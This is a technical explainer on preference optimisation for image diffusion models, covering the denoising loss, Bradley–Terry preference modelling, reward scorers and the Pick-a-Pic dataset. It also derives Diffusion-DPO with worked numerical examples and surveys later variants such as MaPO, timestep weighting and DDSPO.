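# Preference optimisation for image diffusion models, and who supplies the preference labels

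## Image diffusion models and preference labels

An image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually to fit a written prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of these models. In preference optimisation, developers train such a model further on pairs of images for the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which image is better. The training adjusts the model to favour images like the winners over images like the losers. The labels can come from a person, from a small model trained to predict people's choices, or from a large general model prompted to compare the two pictures. These sources differ in cost and in the mistakes they make, and an image model trained on the labels can pick up those mistakes.

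### How a diffusion model learns to make images

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that most later systems build on. Each training step takes a clean image x_0, picks a random time step t between 1 and some maximum T, draws a field of Gaussian noise ε the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows. At small t the picture is nearly clean, and at t = T almost nothing of it remains. The network receives x_t, the time step and the prompt c, and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, c). Training lowers the denoising error, which is the squared difference between the true noise and the guess:

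‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

If a pixel has value 0.5 and the noise drawn for it is −1, then at a step where α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network receives −0.2 and should predict −1; a prediction of −0.9 adds 0.01 to the error. It can't always be right, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the best prediction under this loss is the average of the noise over all those possibilities.

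To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction. It then adds a small amount of fresh noise, except at the last step, and repeats until t reaches zero. The early steps determine the layout and the late ones fill in detail. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000, so each image took a thousand passes through the network; better numerical solvers have since reduced that number. Many later systems also work on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels, which reduces computation without changing the equations.

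Work on these models very often uses classifier-free guidance. Developers blank out the prompt in some training steps, typically a tenth, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. The sampler then uses ω × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − ω) × (prediction without). A weight ω above 1 ties the image more closely to the prompt but usually reduces variety somewhat.

Flow matching trains the network to predict a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a sample should move along a smooth path from noise to image, and the model generates an image by following it. Lai and colleagues treat flow matching and noise removal as mathematically equivalent, so a preference method written for one can usually be rewritten for the other.

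### What the denoising error leaves out

This loss rewards a network for reproducing the training images in the proportions in which they occur, regardless of what people like. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "a dog on a beach" are blurred snapshots with slanted horizons, a perfectly trained model will make such snapshots a tenth of the time for that caption. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes the usual complaint that images are technically plausible but miss an artistic nuance or part of a complicated prompt.

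The original experiments suggested that a model which fits the data better doesn't necessarily produce better-looking images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues compared training on a proper bound on the likelihood of the data with training on the simplified loss above. The simplified loss gave a slightly worse likelihood bound (3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70, where lower is better) but far better images by FID, a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones (3.17 against 13.51, where lower is also better). They also found that more than half of the information in their model's encoding of an image described distortions too small to see. Neither the likelihood bound nor FID measures human taste.

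Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on good images alone, helps by increasing the proportion of good images in the model's training data, but it provides no examples of images labelled as bad.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is two images for the same prompt, one marked the winner and the other the loser. To turn such marks into a training signal, researchers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each image has a hidden score r for its prompt, and that

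P(winner beats loser) = σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If one image scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so roughly 73 people in 100 should pick the first image. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and with a gap of 3, about 95 people in 100 should pick the higher-scoring image.

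A reward model is a network fitted to supply these scores. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all the marked pairs, which raises each winner's score r_w and lowers each loser's score r_l with a gradient of size 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). The gradient is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. If the network scores the better image higher by 3 but the label names the other one, the gradient is 0.95 in the wrong direction. Partly for this reason, the kind of mistake a labeller makes matters as well as the number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the generator itself, without a separate reward model.

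The formula also assumes that all images for a prompt can be placed on one scale, so it can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Where people disagree, it averages their preferences. In the example above, 27 people in 100 genuinely prefer the second image, but a dataset with one label per pair records only one person's choice.

### Three sources of labels

Human labels are the obvious choice, but they are slow to collect. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images for their match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, producing 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts in two months. It also matters who supplies the labels. Hired annotators judge prompts written by other people, whereas the choices in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) came from web app users who compared two images for their own prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that the users of one app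 may not represent the wider public, and the same could be said of the 57 employees who ranked the images for HPD v2, another large dataset.

A preference scorer is a model that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number. The three in common use are PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) created HPSv2 by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that measures how well a text and an image match, on HPD v2, a dataset of 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images. PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, and ImageReward on its own annotators' rankings. Once a scorer exists, labelling another million pairs takes only computing time, since the image with the higher score in each pair is labelled the winner. Each label is a prediction of what a particular group of people would have said, so a method that uses a scorer still depends on the hundreds of thousands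 of human labels used to train it.

The predictions are not very accurate. Liu and colleagues collected figures for how often each scorer picks the image that people picked, where guessing would give 50%:

| Scorer | ImageReward's test pairs | HPD v2 test pairs | Pick-a-Pic test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 54.3% | 71.2% | 60.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
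| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 70.6% | 61.1% |

They conclude that a scorer tends to do best on the dataset it was trained on. That holds here for HPSv2 and PickScore, but HPSv2 does slightly better than ImageReward on ImageReward's own pairs. The last row is more worrying, because on the other datasets ImageReward does only about as well as plain CLIP, which was not trained on preference labels. Part of the shortfall in every row arises because two people often disagree about a pair, and no scorer can match both.

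The remaining source is a multimodal judge, a general model that reads text and images, such as GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL, prompted to choose the better image. Nobody has to collect image preferences first, and the developer can change what counts as better by rewriting the instructions. However, Liu and colleagues note that these judges inherit biases from their training, tend to favour an image because of its position in the prompt, and are limited in quality by what the underlying model can perceive. How often they agree with people varies greatly with the kind of image pair.

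### Measuring the trained model

The most direct test is a win rate in blind human comparison. Evaluators generate one image from each of two models for the same prompt, hide which is which, and ask people to choose. A win rate of 50% means no difference. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) calls human comparison the gold standard but notes that it is costly to scale. Small studies are also noisy. With 500 independent votes, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a win rate of 52% is weak evidence that one model is better.

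Because collecting human votes is expensive, most papers generate images for a fixed list of prompts and report the mean PickScore, HPS or ImageReward value. The three scorers use different scales, so a rise of 0.2 on one can't be compared with a rise of 0.2 on another. How much a rise in score would change human votes depends on how well the scorer predicts people's preferences for that kind of image.

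GenEval tests only whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, not how good it looks. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of three [objects]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. An object detector finds and counts the objects, and the program compares the positions of their bounding boxes to check whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. To check colour, the program crops each object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour. An image passes only if every element is correct. Ghosh and colleagues checked the method against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images and found 83% agreement, close to the 88% agreement between annotators.

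That 83% dates from 2023, and the detector is less reliable on newer generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each image that eight generators made for the GenEval prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the automatic score was 44.8 and the human score was 42.5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, they were 75.4 and 93.1. Such errors can reverse a ranking. The automatic score put Gemini behind a model called Bagel (78.8), although people scored Bagel well below Gemini, at 87.7. Papers often claim progress on gains of two or three points, which are much smaller than these errors.

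*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generation without retraining, provides similar evidence. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of its images that the GenEval detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only failed images, so it could not find any that had wrongly passed, and GPT-5.5 is itself a multimodal judge. Still, GenEval scores for older generators such as SDXL (53.5 automatic, 56.6 human) are reasonably reliable, but small differences between the scores of recent generators are not.

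### Scoring a model with its own labeller

Suppose a scorer rates saturated colours more highly than people do, and it is used to label a hundred thousand pairs. Among images of similar merit, it scores the more colourful one higher, so the image model trained on those pairs learns to raise the saturation. If the same scorer is then used to evaluate the model, the average score rises partly because the images improved and partly because they became more garish, and the two effects cannot be separated from the score alone. Liu and colleagues call this evaluation hacking and warn that using a very similar scorer is nearly as bad as using the same one.

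The rise in score confirms that training moved the model towards its labels, which doesn't always happen. But the score would have risen whether or not people liked the results. If this kind of optimisation is pushed far enough, it typically improves the true objective for a while and then damages it as the score keeps rising.

The same problem arises when the scorer only filtered the data. If people labelled every pair but the developers kept only those where PickScore's ranking matched, PickScore's errors still shaped the training set. A weaker form of the problem occurs when a model trained on the human Pick-a-Pic choices is graded by PickScore, which was trained on those choices too, so a good result may reflect the habits of one app's users. Switching to HPSv2 helps somewhat because it was trained on other people's choices, though scorers built on similar base models may well share errors.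 GenEval is more independent because its detector was not trained on preferences, but it uses CLIP to classify colours, and HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Fresh votes from people who had no part in the labelling avoid the problem, with the usual expense of collecting them.

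## Diffusion-DPO trained on the Pick-a-Pic human choices

Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO, a method originally developed to train language models, to image diffusion models. In most published comparisons, the preference labels come from users of the Pick-a-Pic web app. DPO's derivation for language models is exact if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Adapting it to diffusion models required several more steps, some of which are approximate.

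### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Before DPO, developers usually taught a language model people's preferences in two stages, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fitted a reward model to labelled pairs of responses, then trained the language model by trial and error to write text that the reward model scored highly. The second stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and the language model has to keep generating new text throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss on the pairs.

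Write p(x | c) for the probability that a model produces output x for prompt c, and p_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The second stage of RLHF looks for the p that maximises

E[ r(c, x) ] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here r is the reward and E is the average over outputs drawn from p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as p favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Without this penalty, p could end up producing only one high-scoring output, or outputs so unlike the training pairs that the reward model's scores are unreliable. β sets the strength of the penalty.

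Both terms are averages over p, so they combine into one:

−β E[ log( p(x | c) / ( p_ref(x | c) exp(r(c, x)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its total over all possible outputs Z(c), the normalising constant, and divide by it:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

The objective now equals β log Z(c) − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and a divergence is never negative, so the best model is p*. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often and one scores 1 higher than the other. With β = 1, the best model produces the higher-scoring image 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and falls to about 52% with β = 10.

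Nobody can compute Z(c), because it is a sum over every output the model could produce. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the best model:

r(c, x) = β log( p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β log Z(c)

Two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z(c), and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, so the unknown constant cancels. Putting the model in training, p_θ, in place of p* and using the −log σ loss that would otherwise train a reward model gives the DPO loss:

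L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ] − β log[ p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ] )

Everything in the large bracket is the logit, the model's estimate of how far the winner's reward exceeds the loser's. Training raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, weighted by 1 − σ(logit) as in reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a language model degenerate. They also proved that the substitution doesn't limit which rewards can be represented. Under mild assumptions, any reward can be represented by some model p, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons.

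### From likelihoods to denoising errors

The DPO loss needs p_θ(x_w | c), the probability of one particular output. A language model's output probability is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. A diffusion model reaches an image through a long series of noisier images, and a vast number of such paths could end at the same picture. The picture's probability is a sum over all these paths, which nobody can compute directly. Lai and colleagues describe another way to calculate it, by solving a differential equation while tracking how the model expands and contracts the space of images, but this is too slow to repeat for every training pair. Training through the whole sampling chain can also make the gradients vanish or explode.

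Wallace and colleagues derived Diffusion-DPO using paths instead of finished images. A path x_0:T is the series from pure noise x_T to the clean image x_0. Its probability is easy to write down because it is the probability of the starting noise times the probability of each denoising step, which is Gaussian. The rest of the derivation is as before, with a reward for each path and a divergence between distributions of paths. This changes the objective slightly. Two models can reach the same images by different paths, so the divergence between their paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images, and the same β constrains the model more tightly.

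The reward of an image becomes the average reward of the paths that lead to it, which gives

−log σ( β E_paths[ log( p_θ(x_0:T,w) / p_ref(x_0:T,w) ) − log( p_θ(x_0:T,l) / p_ref(x_0:T,l) ) ] )

This is still impractical. The average is over the paths the model would have taken to these two particular images, but sampling starts from noise and could end at any image. Each path also has hundreds or thousands of steps, and every step needs a pass through both the trained and the reference network.

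Diffusion-DPO uses Jensen's inequality to avoid computing the loss over a whole path. The log ratio for a path is the sum of the log ratios of its T steps, which is T times their average. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Training can therefore pick one random time step, multiply its log ratio by T, and compute the loss from that alone. On average, this loss is an upper bound on the path loss, though the bound can be loose. For example, if a path had two steps that gave logits of 3 and −1, the loss at their average of 1 would be 0.31, but the average of the two losses would be 0.68.

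Diffusion-DPO gets the noisy images along the path by adding random noise to each finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training. Liu and colleagues describe this as approximating the model's reverse process with the forward one. The approximation would be exact if the model's denoising perfectly reversed the noising. A well-trained starting model comes fairly close, but preference training deliberately moves the model away from the distribution it first learned, so the match may get worse as training continues.

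*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) presents the same derivation but applies the forward noising first and Jensen's inequality second. This order makes it easier to see that the final loss is an upper bound on an approximate loss, so a low value does not guarantee that the original path loss is low.

*Inversion-DPO* (2025) tested an alternative to approximating each path by forward noising: it recovers the path by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image. In two settings, its three automatic scores were within about 1% of those from forward noising, but in the user study people chose Inversion-DPO's images over Diffusion-DPO's 73% of the time. Inversion also assumes that the sampler passes through roughly the same images backwards as forwards. The forward-noising approximation may be nearly harmless,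 or it may make the images worse in ways that the automatic scores miss.

The last step turns probabilities into denoising errors. Given a noisy image and the clean image behind it, the correct distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image is a Gaussian whose centre depends on the noise that was added. The network's distribution is also a Gaussian, with its centre calculated from the predicted noise. When the two variances are equal and fixed, the divergence is exactly the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, times a factor ω_t that depends only on the time step. In practice ω_t is often left out, which gives some noise levels more influence than the derivation would. For example, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the logit with a single constant β in front of the errors.

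Let e_w and e_l be the trained model's denoising errors on the winner and the loser, and let e_w,ref and e_l,ref be the reference model's. With ω_t left out, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

L = −log σ( −βT [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

Each training step takes one preference pair, picks a time step and adds noise to both images. The trained and reference networks each predict the noise in both images, which gives the four errors, and the update changes only the trained network. The model doesn't generate any images during training. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to the winner and the loser, which makes the comparison less random. Their final, simplified loss also drops the −log σ and keeps only the weighted difference in errors. This removes the weight of 1 − σ(logit), so pairs that the model already orders correctly still affect the update as strongly as the others.

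### A worked example

In an example with βT = 500, the reference model's error at some time step is 0.200 on the winner and 0.300 on the loser. Before training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the logit is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. After some training, the model is slightly better at denoising the winner, with an error of 0.198, and slightly worse at denoising the loser, with an error of 0.301, as intended. The bracket is then (0.198 − 0.200) − (0.301 − 0.300) = −0.003, the logit is 500 × 0.003 = 1.5, and the loss is about 0.20.

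| State of the trained model | Winner error | Loser error | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Winner better, loser slightly worse | 0.198 | 0.301 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Both worse | 0.205 | 0.310 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Winner better, loser unchanged | 0.195 | 0.300 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the loss has fallen to 0.08 even though the model denoises the winner worse than it did before training. The loser's error rose by 0.010 and the winner's by only 0.005, and the loss depends only on the difference between these changes. The last row has the same loss, but there the model did get better at denoising the winner.

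The undesirable outcome is also easier to reach. Part of the noise in any image is unpredictable, so the winner's error can fall only so far, whereas the loser's error can rise without limit. The two images also share a prompt and often look alike, so changes that worsen the network's predictions for one tend to worsen them for the other. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the images are improving, and several later methods alter the loss to stop the winner's error from rising.

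A wrong label harms the model more than a correct one helps it. If the model is at the second row and the label on a pair like this one is reversed, the logit is −1.5, the loss is 1.70, and the weight on the update is 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the correct label. The update is about four and a half times as large and goes in the wrong direction.

β is very large compared with the errors. *ToPO* (2026), a later method for training on the same kind of pairs, sets it to 2,000. The trained and reference networks are nearly identical, so their errors differ only in the third decimal place or so, and the loss needs a large multiplier for that difference to matter. If βT were 2,000 in the example, the gap of 0.003 would give a logit of 6 and a loss of 0.002, so the pair would have almost no effect on training. A large β thus keeps the model near its reference, because a tiny change is enough to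 bring each pair's loss close to zero.

Even so, too much training can make the model worse. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested Diffusion-DPO on a toy problem where the "images" were points on a plane, drawn from eight clusters. They marked four clusters as good and four as bad, and trained a small network on random pairs. Ideally, the network would have kept producing points from all four good clusters. Instead it drifted away from that distribution, and with too much training it overfitted and suffered mode collapse, meaning it stopped producing some of the points it should. The experiment had no labelling mistakes, so better labels alone would not have prevented the problem.

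### How Pick-a-Pic gathered its labels

Pick-a-Pic's labels are a by-product of people generating images. *Pick-a-Pic* describes a web app in which a user typed a prompt, received two images, and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the process repeated until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the creators also tried showing four images, or two without the option of a tie. Two images with ties kept users more engaged and gave better agreement between raters.

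The creators recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and asked them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. They banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. They also limited each user to 1,000 interactions, but raised the limit from time to time. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. The dataset's main attraction is that these users were unpaid and had their own reasons to care which image was better.

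Most later work uses version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) counts 959,040 preference pairs in its training set. *ToPO* removes the ties, which it puts at about 12% of the pairs, leaving 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. Other papers round the total to 900,000 or a million. The counts differ mostly because some include ties and others don't.

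The number of prompts is perhaps more important than the number of pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) points out that the roughly one million entries share only about 59,000 prompts. The 851,293 untied pairs therefore average about 14 per prompt, and many contain the same picture because the app kept the preferred image on screen, so they are far from independent evidence. When the Pick-a-Pic team trained PickScore, they gave less weight to examples with frequent prompts so that a few popular prompts would not dominate. The Diffusion-DPO loss, as usually written, has no such correction, so a user who spent an hour on one prompt has much more influence than one who made a single comparison.

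Other people also have trouble predicting the labels. *Pick-a-Pic* asked its authors' friends and colleagues to predict which image the original user had picked. They scored 68.0%, while random guessing would have scored 56.8%, because the scoring gave half a point when only one of the two answers was a tie. So people who saw the same prompt and images got only about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect prediction. Some of the shortfall must be due to carelessness, which the paper acknowledges along with unsuitable content that slipped through and any biases the users had. But a user who types "a castle at night" may have a particular castle in mind, and a stranger can't know that. A label that is correct for that user may then act as noise when training a model that is given only the prompt.

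Another difficulty is that the two images often came from different generators. The app used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model called Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and variants of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and it varied the strength of classifier-free guidance. Users usually preferred Dreamlike's images to those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL images made with a guidance weight of 9 to those made with a weight of 3. High guidance tends to produce more vivid pictures. A model trained on these labels therefore partly learns the general look of the generators and settings people liked, which has little to do with the prompt.

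Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for pairs generated by the reference model, but the Pick-a-Pic images come from other models. When pairs from the reference model are not available, they suggest first fine-tuning it on the winners, to bring it closer to the source of the pairs. The mismatch is probably worst for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), which is older and weaker than most of the models in the Pick-a-Pic app. A losing SDXL image may be better than anything SD1.5 can make, but training still pushes SD1.5 away from it. The images are also dated, with resolutions of only 512 to 768 pixels. In addition, the winner of a pair is often better in one respect and worse in another.

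### What the training achieves

Developers of later methods have repeatedly re-tested the released Diffusion-DPO models. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them and the untuned original models under the same conditions. For the scorers below, they generated four images for each prompt in the Pick-a-Pic v2 test set and averaged the scores. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2.

| Model | Measure | Before | After Diffusion-DPO |
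|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | PickScore | 20.57 | 20.95 |
| SD1.5 | HPSv2.1 | 25.02 | 26.12 |
| SD1.5 | ImageReward | 0.085 | 0.297 |
| SD1.5 | GenEval | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| SDXL | GenEval | 55.6 | 58.0 |

PickScore is trained so that σ, the logistic function, of the gap between two images' scores fits people's choices between them. If the published figures are on that scale, a PickScore gain of 0.38 means that about 59 people in 100 would pick the newer image. That is a real but modest improvement for a dataset of this size. PickScore is also likely to overstate the improvement in a model trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the rises in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are more reassuring.

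The gain also carries over to other prompts, though not always in full. For SD1.5, PickScore rose by 0.45 on the HPD v2 test prompts and by 0.24 on PartiPrompts, another standard list. *ToPO* measured the released SD1.5 model on 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts and got a PickScore of 20.947, almost the same as ViPO's figure. Its ImageReward was 0.250, against ViPO's 0.297. Some difference is natural because the prompts were not the same, but an ImageReward gain of a few hundredths is only about the size of this gap.

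SD1.5 made much less progress on GenEval, where its total rose by 0.7 points. Images with two requested objects passed slightly more often (39.9%, up from 37.6%), but the already tiny pass rates for relative position and for giving two objects different colours both fell. SDXL improved more, by 2.4 points overall. Its pass rate rose from 75.3% to 82.6% for two objects and from 43.8% to 49.1% for counting, but fell from 89.6% to 85.1% for single-object colour. The overall gain is barely larger than the gap between ViPO's score for the untuned SDXL and the one from Kamath and colleagues, though comparing before and after within one set-up avoids most of that problem. Human choices between whole images seem to be a weak way to teach a model where to put things, and Diffusion-DPO gets no information about why a user preferred a picture.

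Win rates for SDXL give a similar impression. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a Diffusion-DPO version with the original on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts and counted how often automatic scorers preferred the new image. The average was 65%, but scorers ranged from 73% down to 51%, which is no visible difference.

In the votes reported in *Inversion-DPO*, people preferred that method's images to plain SDXL's 67% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 73% of the time. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, Diffusion-DPO would win only about 43% of comparisons with the SDXL it started from. This conflicts with the automatic scores, but it is an indirect estimate from one study by the developers of a rival method, and a direct comparison could well come out differently.

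There is better evidence that the losers in the pairs are useful. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* trained SD1.5 and SDXL on 1,250 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone and with Diffusion-DPO on winners and losers. On PartiPrompts, Diffusion-DPO had the higher average PickScore, at 21.76 against 21.64 for SD1.5 and 22.57 against 22.01 for SDXL. Both gaps were several times the variation between random seeds. Diffusion-DPO also scored higher on HPSv3, a newer scorer, for both models.

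Adding more human labels did not help in the same way. The researchers had ranked the Pick-a-Pic pairs with PickScore and kept the top 5,000, to weed out ambiguous or poor ones. When they extended the set down the ranking towards 100,000 pairs, all with their human labels, the trained SD1.5 model's PickScore got worse. Because PickScore both ranked the pairs and graded the result, the experiment favours the top-ranked pairs and can't show that people would have noticed the decline. It does suggest that a few thousand clear choices can work better for Diffusion-DPO than many more doubtful ones.

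## Later changes to the Diffusion-DPO loss

Most methods that followed Diffusion-DPO keep its pairs of winning and losing images but change the loss to try to fix four weaknesses. The reference model stays fixed throughout training, one label covers every noise level, the loss can fall while the model gets worse at both images, and adding fresh noise to a finished image works poorly for the newer flow models.

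### Moving or removing the reference model

With a fixed reference, a pair loses much of its influence after a tiny change in the model's errors, as in the worked example above. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* addresses this by copying the trained model into the reference every 32, 64 or 128 training steps. Right after a copy, the two networks are identical, so every logit returns to zero and every pair regains its initial weight.

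Copying without limit ruined the images, because a reference that has itself drifted no longer keeps the model near anything good. The researchers therefore track how far the reference has moved from the original model. Up to a constant factor, their estimate is

D = | average over a few winners of (e_ref − e_start) |

where e_ref and e_start are the denoising errors of the current reference and the original model. Once D passes a threshold (0.005 for SD1.5), the copying stops.

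They trained SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 and counted how often automatic scorers preferred the trained model's image to the untuned model's image for the same prompt and random seed. Averaged over five scorers, the win rate was 69.4% for ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 76.8% with the moving reference. Cutting β from 5,000 to 1,000, a more obvious way to loosen the constraint, left the average at about 69.5%.

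In the same experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone also reached 76.8%, well ahead of Diffusion-DPO. This result is awkward for preference training in general, and it conflicts with the small experiment on 1,250 pairs described earlier, in which the losers helped. For SDXL, Diffusion-DPO did better. In the tests reported in *ToPO*, it raised SDXL's PickScore from 21.87 to 22.26, while fine-tuning on winners lowered it to 21.48. This is probably because Pick-a-Pic's winners are better than most SD1.5 images but no better than SDXL's own. SD1.5 therefore probably gains from copying the winners and is held back by staying close to a weak reference.

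Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, call this problem reference mismatch. They argue that the further the preference images lie from what the starting model produces, the more harm the reference does. Their method, MaPO, has no reference model:

L = e_w + (1/β) × [ −log σ( φ(e_w) − φ(e_l) ) ], with φ(u) = ( u / (exp(u) − 1) )^β

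The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. The second favours a gap between winner and loser. φ turns a denoising error into a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the error rises, and β controls how steeply. Since the score can't go below 0, continuing to raise the loser's error soon brings no further benefit, unlike in Diffusion-DPO.

To test the argument, Hong and colleagues built training pairs for three narrower tasks (safer images, East Asian facial features and a cartoon style), using 20,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and images from a newer generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch and was largest for the cartoon style. However, the multimodal judges Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o both filtered the training images and graded the results, so any quirk in their judgement could have shaped the training data and inflated the grades.

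On ordinary Pick-a-Pic training, where the mismatch is smallest, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO gave SDXL the same PickScore (22.9) and almost the same HPSv2.1 score. Other teams found the released MaPO model weaker. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, its average win rate over plain SDXL was 60%, compared with 65% for Diffusion-DPO. Jiang and colleagues got nearly the same two figures with a different set of scorers and prompts. MaPO's clearest advantage is efficiency. It runs only one network, so training took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less memory.

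### One label for every noise level

A person labels a finished image, but Diffusion-DPO applies that label at a random time step, where the image can be anything from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. If someone chose a picture for its sharper brickwork, the label provides little information about the noisy steps that determine the layout, but the loss uses it as if it were equally informative there.

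Timestep weighting changes how much each noise level counts. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* multiplies the logit by a factor λ(t):

L = −log σ( −βT λ(t) [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] ), with λ(t) = 1 + a × norm(σ_t / α_t)

Here σ_t / α_t is the ratio of noise to image from the noising formula, norm rescales it across the time steps, and a is 1 or 2. The weight is therefore largest at the noisiest steps. The researchers chose to weight these steps more after measuring how far the trained model's errors had moved from the reference's in each of ten noise intervals, using 500 validation pairs per interval. The errors had changed much less at the noisiest levels, so the model was learning less about layout than about detail. They never let λ fall below 1, because it also scales β, and too small a value lets the model drift and degenerate.

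With the moving reference, sampling the noisy steps more often and weighting them by λ raised SD1.5's average win rate from 76.8% to 78.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from λ. With a fixed reference, the extra sampling alone lowered the average from 69.4% to 67.8%.

The team also checked the full method against human labels. On 5,000 validation pairs, they counted how often the trained model's errors, measured relative to the reference's, favoured the image that people had picked. The rate was 60% for the full method and 48% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. The Diffusion-DPO result is no better than chance, even though scorers clearly prefer that model's images to the original model's.

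DDSPO, the method in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, changes what the network has to predict at each step. In Diffusion-DPO the target is the noise added to a finished winner or loser. DDSPO allows any target that represents better or worse denoising at that particular step, which makes Diffusion-DPO a special case. In practice, both targets come from the reference model. The good target is its prediction with the full prompt c, and the bad target is its prediction with a damaged prompt c⁻, from which a program has deleted 40% to 70% of the words at random. Leaving out the time step, the loss is

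L = −log σ( −β [ ‖ε_ref(x_w, c) − ε_θ(x_w, c)‖² − ( ‖ε_ref(x_l, c⁻) − ε_θ(x_l, c)‖² − ‖ε_ref(x_l, c⁻) − ε_ref(x_l, c)‖² ) ] )

where x_w and x_l are noisy versions of images generated from the full and damaged prompts. The first squared difference keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the winner. The remaining terms push it away from what the reference would predict if much of the prompt were missing. This resembles classifier-free guidance, which also moves away from a prediction made with less information, but here the training builds the effect into the network.

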